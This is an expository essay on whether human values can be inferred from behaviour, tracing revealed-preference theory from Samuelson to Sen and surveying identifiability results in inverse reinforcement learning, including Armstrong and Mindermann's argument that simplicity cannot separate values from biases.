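# Can human values be inferred from behaviour, and are counterfactuals about simple acts safer than counterfactuals about abstract behaviour?

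## What does it mean to infer someone's values from behaviour?

Value inference means working out what people care about from what they do. Economists have practised a version of it since the 1930s, when they began to infer consumers' preferences from their purchases. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) later took up the idea because a machine meant to serve people needs some account of what they want, and nobody knows how to write a complete one. But people also act out of habit, on false beliefs and against their own better judgement, so their behaviour is uncertain evidence of their values.

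Some writers on AI safety would rather not infer people's values from their behaviour. They would make a machine depend directly on people's choices, through statements about what would happen if people acted in a given way. In 2021 a writer on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, expressed more confidence in such statements when they concerned simple acts rather than broad patterns of behaviour. The appeal of avoiding the inference depends partly on how badly it works.

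### Mira and the cake

Suppose Mira has cake in her kitchen on ten evenings. She eats some on eight of them, and says she wishes she didn't. Her values are whatever she cares about for its own sake, and her behaviour fits more than one account of them. Perhaps she values the pleasure of cake and her stated regret is insincere. Perhaps she values her health, and the eight evenings are lapses. Or perhaps she cares about both and has never settled how much of one she would give up for the other.

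Three terms from AI research make the puzzle more exact. A *policy* is a complete rule for what an agent does in each situation, and it formally represents behaviour. For the situation "an evening with cake in the kitchen", Mira's policy might be to eat the cake with probability 0.8 and leave it with probability 0.2. Ten evenings give only an estimate of those probabilities, and the full policy would also cover dinners with friends, evenings when she is ill and many other situations that no observer will ever see.

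A *reward function* represents an agent's values formally by assigning a number to each action in each situation, according to how good that action is for the agent there. If Mira values the pleasure of cake above all, her reward function might give 1 to eating and 0 to leaving. If she values her health more, those numbers might be swapped.

The *planner* is whatever turns the reward function into the policy, including all of the person's biases and mistakes. If R is the reward function, p the planner and π the policy, then π = p(R). An observer of Mira's evenings sees only samples of π, so inferring her values means working back from π to R without having seen p. Her behaviour is exactly what we would get from the reward function that favours cake and a planner that picks the better option eight times in ten, or from the reward function that favours her health and a planner that gives in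 to temptation eight times in ten.

### Counterfactuals and interventions

A *counterfactual* is a statement of what would happen if something were different, such as "If Mira had left the cake on Tuesday, she would have slept well." Evaluating a counterfactual requires a causal model, which lists some variables and the influences among them.

A diagram has three boxes, labelled "hard day at work", "eats cake" and "sleeps badly". One arrow runs from the hard day to the cake, because Mira eats when she is tired. Another runs from the hard day to the bad sleep, because worry keeps her awake, and a third runs from the cake to the bad sleep, because sugar also keeps her awake. If a friend merely learns that Mira ate no cake last night, the friend can guess that her day was easy, and for that reason alone will expect her to have slept better.

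An *intervention* instead sets a variable to a chosen value, regardless of its usual causes. On the sheet of paper, we erase the arrow into "eats cake", write "no" in the box and leave everything else as it was. Mira's day is still hard, and worry still keeps her awake. For the counterfactual about Tuesday, we keep what we know about Tuesday (the day was hard), make the same change and follow the remaining arrows forward. Mira avoids the effect of the sugar but may still sleep badly.

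The friend could do all this without any view about what Mira values. Eating cake is a *simple act*, a short and observable piece of behaviour, and its box is easy to draw. A box labelled "cares about her health" would be harder to draw. Caring about health is *abstract behaviour*, a broad pattern or attitude that can show itself in many ways, such as what she eats, whether she exercises and whether she sees a doctor. To set that box to "yes", someone would first have to decide which of those things should change, and by how much.

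### From Samuelson to Sen

The idea of inferring preferences from choices came out of a dispute about whether economics needed psychology. Economists had long explained decisions by the pursuit of pleasure. Around 1900 the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto objected that nobody could measure pleasure accurately, and argued that social scientists should study only how people rank their options. In 1938 the American economist Paul Samuelson went further. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), he proposed to "start anew" and define preference by choice, without reference to mental states. *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* describes this change as a reversal. Earlier theorists had derived choice from preference, while the theory of *revealed preference* starts with choice and treats a preference ordering as only a formal summary of it.

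*Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory* (Demuynck and Hjertstrand, 2019) gives the modern definitions. A bundle is a list of quantities of goods. Suppose Mira buys bundle x at prices p, and a different bundle y would have cost no more, so that p·x ≥ p·y, where p·x is the cost of x at those prices. She has then revealed a preference for x over y. Under Samuelson's consistency condition, the *weak axiom of revealed preference*, she must never also reveal a preference for y over x. If she buys y on another occasion, at prices q, then x must have cost more than she spent on y, so that q·x > q·y.

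Suppose that in the first week cake costs 2 a slice and apples cost 1 each. Mira buys three slices and one apple for 7, although one slice and four apples would have cost only 6. In the second week cake rises to 4 a slice, and she buys one slice and four apples for 8. Her first basket would now have cost 13, so her choices are consistent with the axiom. If cake had instead fallen to 1 and apples had risen to 2, her second basket would have cost 9 and her first only 5, so she would have broken the axiom.

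The weak axiom rules out only direct reversals. A shopper could satisfy it and still reveal a preference for x over y, y over z and z over x, which no single ranking can reproduce. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker therefore proposed a stronger axiom that excludes cycles of any length. Sydney Afriat showed in 1967 that some utility function, which scores bundles by how much the shopper prefers them, fits a finite record of purchases if and only if the record satisfies a slightly relaxed version of Houthakker's axiom. Satisfying the axiom is still not enough to reveal the shopper's ranking. Da Silva and Bonini (2026) point out in *Revealed Preference and Order Representation* that a finite set of choices may fit several orderings equally well.

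Mira's evenings involve no prices, but the axiom has a version for plain menus: someone who chooses X when Y is available must never choose Y and reject X when both are available. Mira chose between cake and no cake ten times, and sometimes chose each. By the axiom, her choices are inconsistent unless she is indifferent between the two or the evenings differed in some way that nobody noted, such as how hungry she was. Her regret suggests that she isn't indifferent, but regret is not a choice, so on Samuelson's terms it does not count. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two ways to treat a person's words, as further behaviour or as a report on her own mind. The second brings back the mental states that Samuelson wanted to remove.

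The objection that matters most here comes from the Indian economist Amartya Sen, who argued that a choice does not show what it was for. In *Rational Fools* (1977), he complained that economists use one preference ordering to represent four things: a person's interests, her welfare, her idea of what should be done and her actual choices. The blog post *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006) reproduces the passage where he lists them. Someone with no use for these distinctions may choose with perfect consistency, he wrote, and still be "a bit of a fool". Mira does have a use for them, because the ordering that describes her choices ranks cake first and the one that describes what she thinks she should do does not.

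*Rational Fools* also separates two motives that pull people away from self-interest. In sympathy, another person's suffering makes one suffer too. In commitment, one acts on principle even when doing so leaves one worse off. To make room for commitment, Sen replaced the single ranking with rankings of rankings. Mira fits this structure. She acts on one ranking, can imagine another in which the cake comes second, and would prefer to be a person who acted on that other ranking. Eight evenings of eating cake cannot show this preference, because the higher ranking does not govern her choices.

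Sixteen years later, Sen (1993) criticised the consistency condition itself in *Internal Consistency of Choice*. He argued that nobody can tell from a set of choices alone whether it is consistent, without also considering the person's objectives, values or norms. The standard illustration is a dinner guest who politely takes nothing when the only fruit left in the bowl is an apple, but takes the apple when there is also an orange. Her choices violate the weak axiom, but they are not confused, because taking the last piece of fruit is a different act from taking one of two.

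A defender can restore consistency by relabelling the option as "the last apple", but only someone who already knows about the guest's manners would think to do so. An observer needs some such knowledge of motives to tell whether two menus are the same, so the inference from choice to value assumes part of its conclusion. I see no way to avoid this problem for Mira either, because whether "cake after a hard day" and "cake after an easy day" are one option or two depends on what the cake means to her.

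Beliefs raise a similar problem. If Mira thinks the cake contains no sugar, the same eight evenings are no evidence that she puts pleasure above health. For reasons like this, the philosopher Daniel Hausman treats preferences as states of mind, and choices as actions that also depend on beliefs. Johanna Thoma has argued that economists often have good reason, for their own purposes, to leave the causes of choice unexamined. Hausman (2024), in *Subjective total comparative evaluations*, disputes her defence of revealed preference and wants the concept of preference made explicit.

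### Why AI researchers took up the idea

Thoma's point is fair for forecasting, since an economist can estimate how much cake a town will buy next month without knowing why anyone buys it. But a machine that does Mira's shopping has to decide whether to bring cake into the house, and whether that serves her depends on why she did what she did on the eight evenings.

Its designers could train the machine to copy her. It would then buy cake as often as she does, lapses included. Copying also gives little guidance once the situation changes. Suppose Mira moves to a town where the shops sell no cake but do sell sweet drinks, fruit and rye bread. A rule about how often she eats cake doesn't cover any of these. Alternatively, the designers could estimate her reward function and let the machine work out what would score well. AI researchers call this estimation *inverse reinforcement learning*,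 because ordinary reinforcement learning runs in the other direction, from a reward function to a policy. With an estimate of how much weight Mira gives to sweetness and to her health, the machine can rank the rye bread against the sweet drinks without having seen her choose between them.

The reward function has that advantage only if it concerns features that carry over, such as sweetness. A table with 1 for eating cake and 0 for leaving it is as useless in the new town as the copied policy. A system trained on many people's shopping could also make a decent guess at what Mira would pick there, but that is still a guess at what she would do, which is what she complains about. A mistaken reward function carries over as easily as a correct one, so a machine that had interpreted the eight evenings as a love of sugar would fill the new kitchen with sweet drinks.

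### The 2021 comment

The LessWrong author tailcalled made the remark in a comment on *Stop button*, tailcalled's own proposal for a machine that lets people shut it down. In the comment, tailcalled first sketches how a machine might learn values. Its designers would choose a range of possible human preferences, draw one set from it at random, simulate people who have those preferences, and score the machine by how well it satisfies them. To score well over many such draws, the machine must have learned to infer people's preferences from their behaviour.

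After sketching the method, tailcalled doubted that it would work in practice. They called it "very dubious" that a machine could learn human values by watching what people do, and also questioned whether such values exist. They preferred applying counterfactuals to "simple concrete behaviors" over "big abstract behaviors", because the simple ones seem more predictable. tailcalled's comment contains no evidence for any of these three claims.

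One claim is that behaviour is a poor guide to values. This could be true even of a person whose values are entirely definite. For example, Mira may value her health above every pleasure, and know it, but still spend ten evenings behaving like someone who cares most about cake.

In a parenthesis, tailcalled also claims that people may not have values at all. If values are something in the mind, their absence would make it impossible to infer them from behaviour. But a strict follower of Samuelson, who also denies that such inner values exist, can still infer preferences, because on that view a preference is just an observable pattern in choices. Doubt about inner values is therefore a reason to doubt the inference only for those who, like Sen and Hausman, take a preference to be more than that pattern.

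The remaining claim, about simple acts, is advice to a designer about which variable in the causal model to set by hand. It could be true even if Mira had definite values that a long enough record would reveal, since it might still be easier to predict whether she will press a button. It could also be false even if both doubts about values were justified, if single acts turned out to be as erratic as everything else people do. More predictable acts aren't necessarily safer either, since a machine could predict almost without error that Mira will eat the cake it brings home, and harm her every time it brings one.

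## Would the behaviour of a perfectly rational person reveal their values?

Mira's lapses make it harder to infer her values from how she spends her evenings, so suppose she never lapses. She always does what is best by her own reward function, and her observer knows this. The observer also knows how her world works and can watch her for as long as necessary. If her behaviour still fits several reward functions, the cause can't be irrationality or a lack of data.

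*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) traces this question to Rudolf Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether someone watching an optimal controller could work out the costs it minimised. In today's terms, he was asking whether the costs are *identifiable*, meaning that enough data would determine them uniquely. Economists took up similar questions in the 1970s.

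### The rewards that explain a policy

Researchers describe the person's world as a *Markov decision process*. It has a set of states s, a set of actions a, and a transition rule T(s′|s, a), which gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes rewards count for less the later they come. The process also includes a reward function R(s, a). In the inverse problem, the observer knows the policy π and every part of the process except R.

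Let V(s) be the total discounted reward that the person can expect if she starts in s and follows π for ever. If she takes some action a once, and only then goes back to π, she can expect

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′|s, a) V(s′),

where the sum runs over the possible next states. Her policy is optimal exactly when no such single departure pays, so that Q(s, π(s)) ≥ Q(s, a) for every state and action. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, characterised the full set of rewards that make a given policy optimal. For rewards that attach to states alone, Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the condition as

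(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a.

R is now a list with one reward per state. P_a is the table of transition probabilities for someone who always takes action a, P_π is the corresponding table for someone who follows π, and I is the identity matrix. The product (I − γP_π)⁻¹R is the list of values V, so the inequality compares the values of the states that π leads to with the values of the states that a leads to.

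Suppose Mira is tired the evening after she eats cake and rested the evening after she doesn't. Let γ be ½, let c be her pleasure in eating cake, and let h be her displeasure at a tired evening. Suppose the observer finds that she never eats cake. Her value V is then 0 when she is rested and −h when she is tired, because she is rested every evening after that. Eating cake once would add c tonight, and tomorrow's tiredness, discounted, would take away h/2. Her policy is therefore optimal whenever c ≤ h/2.

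Many pairs of numbers meet that condition. Mira may like cake but hate being tired (c = 2, h = 6), or dislike cake and not mind being tired (c = −1, h = 0). She may even enjoy being tired, but not enough to eat a cake she loathes (c = −5, h = −8).

It also allows c = 0 and h = 0, which would explain any other policy equally well, because every policy scores zero when every reward is zero. Amin and Singh point out that further experiments can never rule out this explanation, because a person with nothing to gain may behave in any way. But zero rewards give no reason why Mira should leave the cake every night rather than every other night.

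An observer who could see every action that tied for best, and not only the one Mira took, could learn more about her values. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that a zero reward makes all actions tie in all states, so only a reward that is indifferent between all policies could produce the same pattern. But the paper also proves that in all but the smallest decision processes, two rewards can have the same best actions in every state and still rank the other policies differently, because there are finitely many patterns of best actions and uncountably many rankings.

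Early methods dealt with the surplus of rewards by choosing one. The standard rule, as Amin and Singh describe it, selects the reward under which the observed actions beat the alternatives by the widest margin, with a penalty that favours simple rewards. Mira's margin is h/2 − c, so with a light penalty, this kind of rule would assign her the strongest dislikes of cake and tiredness that its limits allowed. If she likes cake, the rule is wrong about her, and her behaviour would not reveal the error.

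### Rescaling and potential shaping

Some of this ambiguity does little harm. Mira's best policy stays the same if the observer multiplies all her rewards by the same positive number or adds the same amount to each. Amin and Singh compare this to counting money in dollars or in cents. It doesn't matter if a machine serves only Mira, but a machine that divides its time between Mira and her brother can't compare the strength of their wishes, because the scales of their rewards are arbitrary.

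Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, described a less obvious change that also leaves the best policy alone. In *potential shaping*, the observer gives each state s an arbitrary number Φ(s), called its potential, and replaces R with

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The person now receives a bonus for arriving in a state with a high potential and pays for leaving it. Over a sequence of states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the extra terms add up to

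[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀).

Every potential after the first is added once and subtracted once, so these terms cancel, and discounting shrinks the last term to zero. This leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the person starts. Every policy's score therefore changes by the same amount, and the same policy is still best.

This proof does not use the transition rule, so it holds in every environment with the same discount factor. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also proves a converse, that without further assumptions about the environment, any change to the reward other than shaping and positive rescaling may make a bad policy look optimal.

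To see shaping at work, take the Mira who likes cake and hates being tired, with c = 2 and h = 6. Let the potential be 0 for rested and −6 for tired. When she is rested and eats cake, her shaped reward is 2 + ½ × (−6) − 0 = −1. The other entries follow in the same way:

| Tonight | Action | Next evening | R | R′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rested | Eats cake | Tired | 2 | −1 |
| Rested | Leaves cake | Rested | 0 | 0 |
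| Tired | Eats cake | Tired | −4 | −1 |
| Tired | Leaves cake | Rested | −6 | 0 |

The last column is the reward function of someone who mildly dislikes cake and doesn't care whether she is tired. Yet the two columns produce the same behaviour, and under both, eating cake is worse than leaving it by 1.

Now suppose the bakery changes its recipe, and the new cake no longer tires anyone. Mira will be rested tomorrow whatever she does, so only tonight's reward matters. She should eat the cake according to the R column, where eating it gives her 2 more than leaving it, but she should still leave it according to the R′ column. A machine that had inferred R′ would keep the new cake from her, although she would enjoy it every night without being tired the next day.

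This does not contradict the proof. If the machine had kept the shaping formula, which depends on the next state, it would have recalculated the reward for eating cake as 2 + 0 − 0 = 2 and reached the right answer. The mistake came from defining the rewards on states and actions under the old recipe. An observer who has only seen cake followed by tiredness cannot tell how much of the −1 belongs to the cake and how much to the next evening.

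Cao and colleagues connect this problem with the economist Robert Lucas's 1976 criticism of economic forecasting. Lucas argued that a model that fits people's past behaviour may fail as soon as a new policy changes their circumstances.

### Watching her in more than one environment

The recipe change that exposed the machine's mistake would also have helped an observer avoid it, because Mira would have started eating cake, which R′ could not explain.

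Amin and Singh build a theory on this idea. They call ambiguity *representational* if no experiment can remove it. This kind comes from rescaling the reward, adding a constant to it, or setting it to zero everywhere, which is consistent with any behaviour. Ambiguity is *experimental* if two rewards explain the behaviour in one environment but would lead to different behaviour in another. In their example, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to square x. It may want only x, or it may also have a weaker liking for a square y along the way. When the experimenters move the walls so that x is at least eleven steps away and y at most four, the agent goes to y, and they learn something about how much it wants each.

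For Mira, the experimenter could vary the recipe so that cake tires her on only a fraction q of occasions. She should eat it when c is greater than qh/2, so with c = 2 and h = 6 she switches from eating the cake to leaving it at q = ⅔. The experimenter tries ½ and she eats it, then ¾ and she leaves it, then ⅝ and she eats it. Each trial halves the range that contains the switching point, so with enough trials the experimenter can find the ratio of c to h to any precision, but not their scale.

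Amin and Singh's general procedure works similarly. The experimenter first has the agent choose between pairs of states to find the best and the worst. In each of the other states, the agent chooses between staying put and taking a gamble that leads to either the best state or the worst. The probability of the best state at which the agent switches gives the reward of its current state on a scale from 0 to 1. Because one experiment can test many states at once, the number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of d/ε, where d is the number of states and ε is the error the experimenter will tolerate.

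The procedure requires an experimenter who can rearrange the agent's world at will, which Amin and Singh call unrealistic, so they also simulated an experimenter who could only build walls in a grid of 100 squares. One square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. Even the best estimate from a single maze was off by more than 5 for at least one square. They had more success when they chose a series of mazes, each meant to rule out as many of the remaining candidate rewards as possible.

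### When the choices are a matter of probability

A person who always takes the best action reveals only which side of a threshold her values fall on. From the two recipes alone, the observer learns that c is at least 0 and at most h/2. A person whose choices vary reveals more, provided the observer knows how they vary.

Cao and colleagues study an agent who receives, on top of her reward, a bonus of λ times the *entropy* of her choice, a measure of how evenly she spreads her probability over the actions. Her best policy is to choose each action with probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/λ). Here we assume that she wants the bonus as well as the reward, and that she pursues both without mistakes. The later discussion of human error covers whether this describes real people.

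Even perfect knowledge of these probabilities in a single environment is not enough to identify the reward function. Cao and colleagues prove that the observer can assign any value to each state and exactly one reward function will then fit the policy, so with n states, n numbers remain free. In Mira's two-state world, one of these numbers is the harmless constant, and the other lets the observer trade her dislike of tiredness against her liking for cake.

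Two environments are usually enough to identify the reward. With λ = 1, the logarithm of Mira's odds of leaving the cake against eating it is h/2 − c under the old recipe and −c under the new one. If c = 2 and h = 6, she eats the old cake on 27 per cent of evenings and the new cake on 88 per cent. The observer gets h/2 − c = 1 and −c = −2 from these frequencies, and solves for h and c. In general, if two agents have the same reward but face sufficiently different transition rules or discount factors, their policies together determine the reward up to a constant. If no reward fits both policies, the observer learns that some assumption was false.

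A change in the discount factor could replace the change of recipe. If Mira were more impatient, with γ = ¼, her log odds would be h/4 − c = −0.5, and combining this equation with the first also gives c = 2 and h = 6. But nobody can adjust a person's patience at will. The observer would have to compare Mira with a less patient person who had the same reward function, and could hardly know that their reward functions matched without already knowing something about their values.

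The difference between the environments must also be large enough to show up in the data. If the discount factors were 0.50 and 0.49, the observer would have to estimate h by dividing a small difference in log odds by 0.01. An error of 0.02 in that difference would move the estimate of h by 2, a third of its true value. Cao and colleagues warn about this sensitivity because any policy estimate from finite data contains some error.

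Economists derived the same formula from a different model, called *dynamic discrete choice*. In it, a person always takes the option with the highest total value, counting its immediate reward and the discounted rewards she expects later. But each immediate reward includes a random element that she can see and the observer can't. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that this model and the entropy model are equivalent when the random element has a particular bell-like distribution with a mean of zero, and λ is 1. An observer then can't tell them apart from any record of states and actions. Mira may eat the old cake on 27 per cent of evenings because she likes to vary her choices, or because on those evenings she happens to want it more.

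Kang also presents a classical method for extracting the reward from one environment, which the economists Magnac and Thesmar published in 2002. It relies on an *anchor action*, whose reward the observer already knows in every state. If the observer assumes that leaving the cake is worth 0 whether Mira is rested or tired, the old-recipe data give c = −1, so she appears to dislike cake. With the true rewards for leaving it, 0 when she is rested and −6 when she is tired, the same data give c = 2. But the observer could not have learned those rewards by watching her eat or leave the old cake.

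According to Cao and colleagues, many IRL methods make such an assumption without stating it. They treat the person as if she were short-sighted and valued every future state equally. Applied to Mira, this assumption again leads to the conclusion that she dislikes cake. Kang's note ends with a 2025 method for estimating rewards from a fixed log of choices, but no method can recover a number that the log doesn't determine.

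### Which ambiguities matter

An observer who can't identify the true reward may not need to. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) examine which rewards each kind of data fails to distinguish, and whether the differences between those rewards would affect the result of each use. By this test, most kinds of data are good enough for finding the best policy in the environment where the observer collected them. As long as the bakery keeps its old recipe, a machine should do the same things in Mira's kitchen whether it uses R or R′.

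Their results on new environments are much less encouraging. Suppose a reward may depend on the next state as well as on the action. Under the old recipe, Mira never woke up rested after eating cake, so any reward for that outcome is consistent with the record. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that wherever the transition rule has changed, even slightly, the old data place no constraint on the expected reward for an action. This holds even if the observer knows the exact Q-value of every action. The theorem concerns the worst case, and it fails if rewards depend only on states and actions. In that case, an observer of choice probabilities still couldn't rule out potential shaping, which was enough to mislead the machine about the new cake.

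Perfect rationality even removes some of the evidence. A strictly optimal Mira who starts out rested never eats cake and so never gets tired, so nobody sees what she would do on a tired evening. The variable Mira sometimes eats cake, so she can be observed both rested and tired.

A person's answers to questions can reveal things about her values that her behaviour can't. Skalse and colleagues show that if she compares short stretches of experience, and errs more often the closer they are in value, her answers determine the reward for everything that can happen. Suppose Mira compares a rested evening with the old cake to a rested evening without it, ignoring what comes afterwards. The evening with cake is better by 2 under R and worse by 1 under R′, so her answers would distinguish R from R′. Comparing whole futures that began in the same state would not distinguish them, because shaping changes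 each future's total by the same amount, −Φ(s₀).

Mira's occasional errors are useful because their frequency measures how much more she values one option than the other. Without errors, her answers would show only which option she values more. But this measurement depends on her errors having exactly the assumed form, and on her being able to judge an evening with cake without thinking about the next day.

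How much a rational person's behaviour reveals therefore depends mainly on how much her circumstances vary. In one unchanging environment, a machine could learn how to act for her there without learning what she cares about. If it also saw her in environments where the same actions had different consequences, it could learn how she trades one thing off against another, up to a scale and a constant. It would still have to know her discount factor and what she believed about the consequences, and her values would have to stay the same. It would also have to know that she was rational. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that observing a person in more environments does not resolve the ambiguity when her rationality is unknown.

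Recipes are easy to vary, but many things people may care about are harder to separate from their consequences. If honesty has always benefited people in Mira's town, her forty years of honest dealing are compatible with her valuing honesty itself and with her valuing only what it brings her. To find out which, someone would have to watch her in a place where honesty left her worse off, and she may never live in one.

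## What can be inferred when a person's irrationality is unknown?

When the experimenter varied the recipe, the point at which Mira switched from eating cake to leaving it showed how much she disliked being tired. This inference worked only because she was rational. If she may be weak-willed, forgetful or misinformed, the switch could instead mean that the new cake smells less tempting, or that she has misjudged her chance of a tired evening. Testing more recipes would produce more switches, but each could be explained in the same ways.

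In a 2018 paper at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, Armstrong and Mindermann worked out how far this doubt extends. They assume the observer knows everything that watching could ever reveal, including how Mira's world works and her entire policy, even what she would do in situations that will never arise. The observer must then split that policy into a reward function and a planner.

### Any values fit any behaviour

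A pair (p, R) of a planner and a reward function is *compatible* with Mira's policy π if p(R) = π, meaning that someone with values R and way of choosing p would behave exactly as she does. According to Theorem 1 of Armstrong and Mindermann, for every policy π and every reward function R there is a planner p such that p(R) = π.

To prove this, let p be the planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives. Then p(R) = π for every R. Mira may love cake, hate it, or care only about her neighbour's roses, and each of these is compatible with her ten evenings and with everything else she will ever do. The second half of the theorem is that any planner that can produce π produces it from at least one reward function. Her behaviour can therefore exclude some planners, such as one that never picks cake, but it can't exclude any reward function.

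Armstrong and Mindermann call this proof trivial, and nobody would believe in a planner that ignores its input. But believable planners can also make the same behaviour fit different values. In the earlier example, Mira's evenings are consistent with a love of health if she gives in to temptation eight times in ten.

An observer who reasons with probabilities meets the same problem as a missing number. To learn from Mira's behaviour, the observer needs P(π|R), the probability that someone with reward function R would follow policy π. This is

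P(π|R) = Σ P(π|R, p) P(p),

where the sum runs over all planners, and P(p) is the probability that the observer gives to each planner before seeing any behaviour. Without P(p) the left-hand side has no value. Armstrong and Mindermann see this as a case of David Hume's is-ought problem: nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without some further premise.

### What the ignorance could cost

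A machine could serve Mira well without knowing her values exactly, so the size of the possible loss matters. The usual measure is *regret*, which is how much less reward a plan earns than the best plan for the same reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann take their bound on regret from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017), which studies robots with unreliable reward signals. In one example, standing in the shower short-circuits a robot's sensor and produces the maximum reading. If any kind of fault is possible, the robot cannot tell whether the false reading is the one for showering or the one for baking cakes. Mira's observer has the same problem, with her behaviour in place of the reading and her unknown planner in place of the fault.

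If m is the machine's plan and Reg(m, R) its regret under R, the bound is

max Reg(m, R) ≥ ½ max Reg(m′, R).

The maximum on the left is over all reward functions, and the maximum on the right is over all reward functions and all plans m′. This means that whatever plan the machine follows, some reward function compatible with Mira's behaviour makes that plan at least half as bad as the worst possible outcome.

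The proof pairs each reward function R with its reverse, −R, since both are compatible with her behaviour by Theorem 1. Suppose plan m earns V under R, and therefore −V under −R. Let V_max and V_min be the highest and lowest totals any plan could earn under R. The regret of m is then V_max − V under R and V − V_min under −R. These add up to V_max − V_min, the largest regret any plan could have under R, so m must have at least half that regret under either R or −R. Choosing the R with the largest V_max − V_min gives the bound.

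Suppose the machine decides on each of ten evenings whether Mira gets cake or fruit. She gains 1 when it picks what she values and loses 1 otherwise. A machine that always brings cake scores 10 if she values cake and −10 if she values fruit. The second outcome is a regret of 20, because always bringing fruit would have scored 10. If it brings cake five times, it scores 0 in both cases, for a regret of 10. Any other mixture has a regret of more than 10 in one of the two cases. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) contains a similar example with two states, only one of which has any value. No plan does better in that example than alternating between the states, which gives up half the attainable value.

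The machine might still serve Mira very well if it happens to guess her planner correctly. But it can't guarantee a better result than it would get by hedging, and a machine that hedges brings her the wrong thing half the time. Everitt and colleagues did not find their theorem surprising, because allowing every possible fault removes any connection between the signal and the truth. A reviewer for NeurIPS (2018) thought that Armstrong and Mindermann had added little to that theorem, and advised them to emphasise their claim about simplicity.

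### Three stories about one evening

Scientists reject contrived explanations using *Occam's razor*, the rule that the simplest explanation that fits the evidence deserves the most credence. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the razor favours planners that ignore their input, though one would expect it to reject them. They construct three *degenerate* pairs from the policy alone.

Suppose it is one of the eight evenings, and Mira takes the cake. (Their policies fix a single action for each situation, so the description of the evening has to include whatever sets the eight apart from the other two.)

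The first pair combines the *indifferent planner*, which returns π for any input, with a reward function that is zero everywhere. On this account, Mira wants nothing, and she would still have taken the cake if she had loved or hated it.

The next pair combines the *greedy planner*, which always picks the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward function R_π that gives 1 to whatever π prescribes and 0 to everything else. Under this pair, Mira wants above all to do exactly what she does. Tonight she most wants to take the cake. Last night, when she left it, she most wanted to leave it, and when she expressed regret this morning, she wanted to express it.

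The *anti-greedy planner* picks the action with the lowest immediate reward. It is paired with the reward −R_π, which gives −1 to whatever action π prescribes. Under this pair, Mira hates everything she does, and she takes the cake tonight because it is her worst option.

All three pairs provably return π, but they would lead a machine to act very differently. If the reward is zero, every outcome is equally good for her, so the machine has no reason to prefer bringing cake or fruit to burning down the kitchen. A machine that acts in her place to maximise R_π copies her, including her lapses, and never finds anything to improve. If it maximises −R_π instead, it avoids whatever she would have done, so it leaves the cake on the eight evenings when she would eat it and eats it on the other two.

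### Why simplicity does not pick the right one

Armstrong and Mindermann apply Occam's razor to programs using *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs an object. A million alternating zeros and ones have low complexity because a short loop can print them. The results of a million coin tosses almost always require a program of about a million bits. To turn this measure into a prior, an observer usually halves an explanation's starting probability for each extra bit of complexity.

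None of the three degenerate pairs can be much more complex than the simplest compatible pair, whatever that is. One short instruction, "apply p to R", turns the simplest pair into π, and a few more, such as "ignore the input and return π", turn π into any of the three degenerate pairs.

This is also a theorem, but it holds only for programming languages that express those instructions briefly. The condition matters because anyone could invent a language in which the symbol 0 stands for the true account of Mira and every other account is very long. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore state the result semi-formally for "reasonable" languages, then prove it for languages in which the instructions add at most c bits, for some c that seems low enough. The NeurIPS reviewer, who had an earlier draft, asked for an upper limit on c, because the number of pairs that count as "among the simplest" grows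 exponentially with it. This is a serious complaint, because if c is 20, a degenerate pair could be among the simplest and still start out a million times less probable than the best.

A similar proof applies to the reverse of the correct pair. Let (p, R) be the pair that captures Mira's real values and lapses. Define −p as the planner that reverses its input before passing it to p, so that (−p)(−R) = p(R) = π. The reversed pair is compatible with everything she does, and in a reasonable language the two minus signs add very little complexity. Under the reversed pair, she dislikes whatever she actually likes, and every lapse counts as a success.

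Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate the reversal with a hand of poker. Alice holds a full house, and Bob can beat it only if he has the two remaining tens. That is unlikely, but he has been betting confidently. Alice calls. She may want money and trust the odds, which favour her. Or she may be in love with Bob, hope to flatter him by losing, and take his confidence as a sign that she will lose. The two reward functions are exact opposites, and calling is the right move under both.

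This shows only that bad explanations are about as simple as the simplest one. To conclude that the razor would prefer a degenerate pair, Armstrong and Mindermann must also show that the reasonable pair, which agrees with human judgements about rationality, is considerably more complex. They conjecture that it is, and support this with arguments they describe as mostly qualitative.

Their main argument is that an account separating Mira's values from her lapses contains more information than the degenerate pairs do, because it implies, for every situation, how far her action falls short of the best one. In an experiment they cite, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed what people would pay for goods, and did so more for chocolate than for wine. Anyone who calls this effect a bias has to say how large it is for each product and person. The degenerate pairs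 contain no such detail, since Mira never errs under the first two and errs by the same amount every time under the third. In a later post, *Preferences and biases, the information argument*, Stuart Armstrong argues that a person's biases and preferences together contain more information than the person's full policy, so the extra must come from somewhere else.

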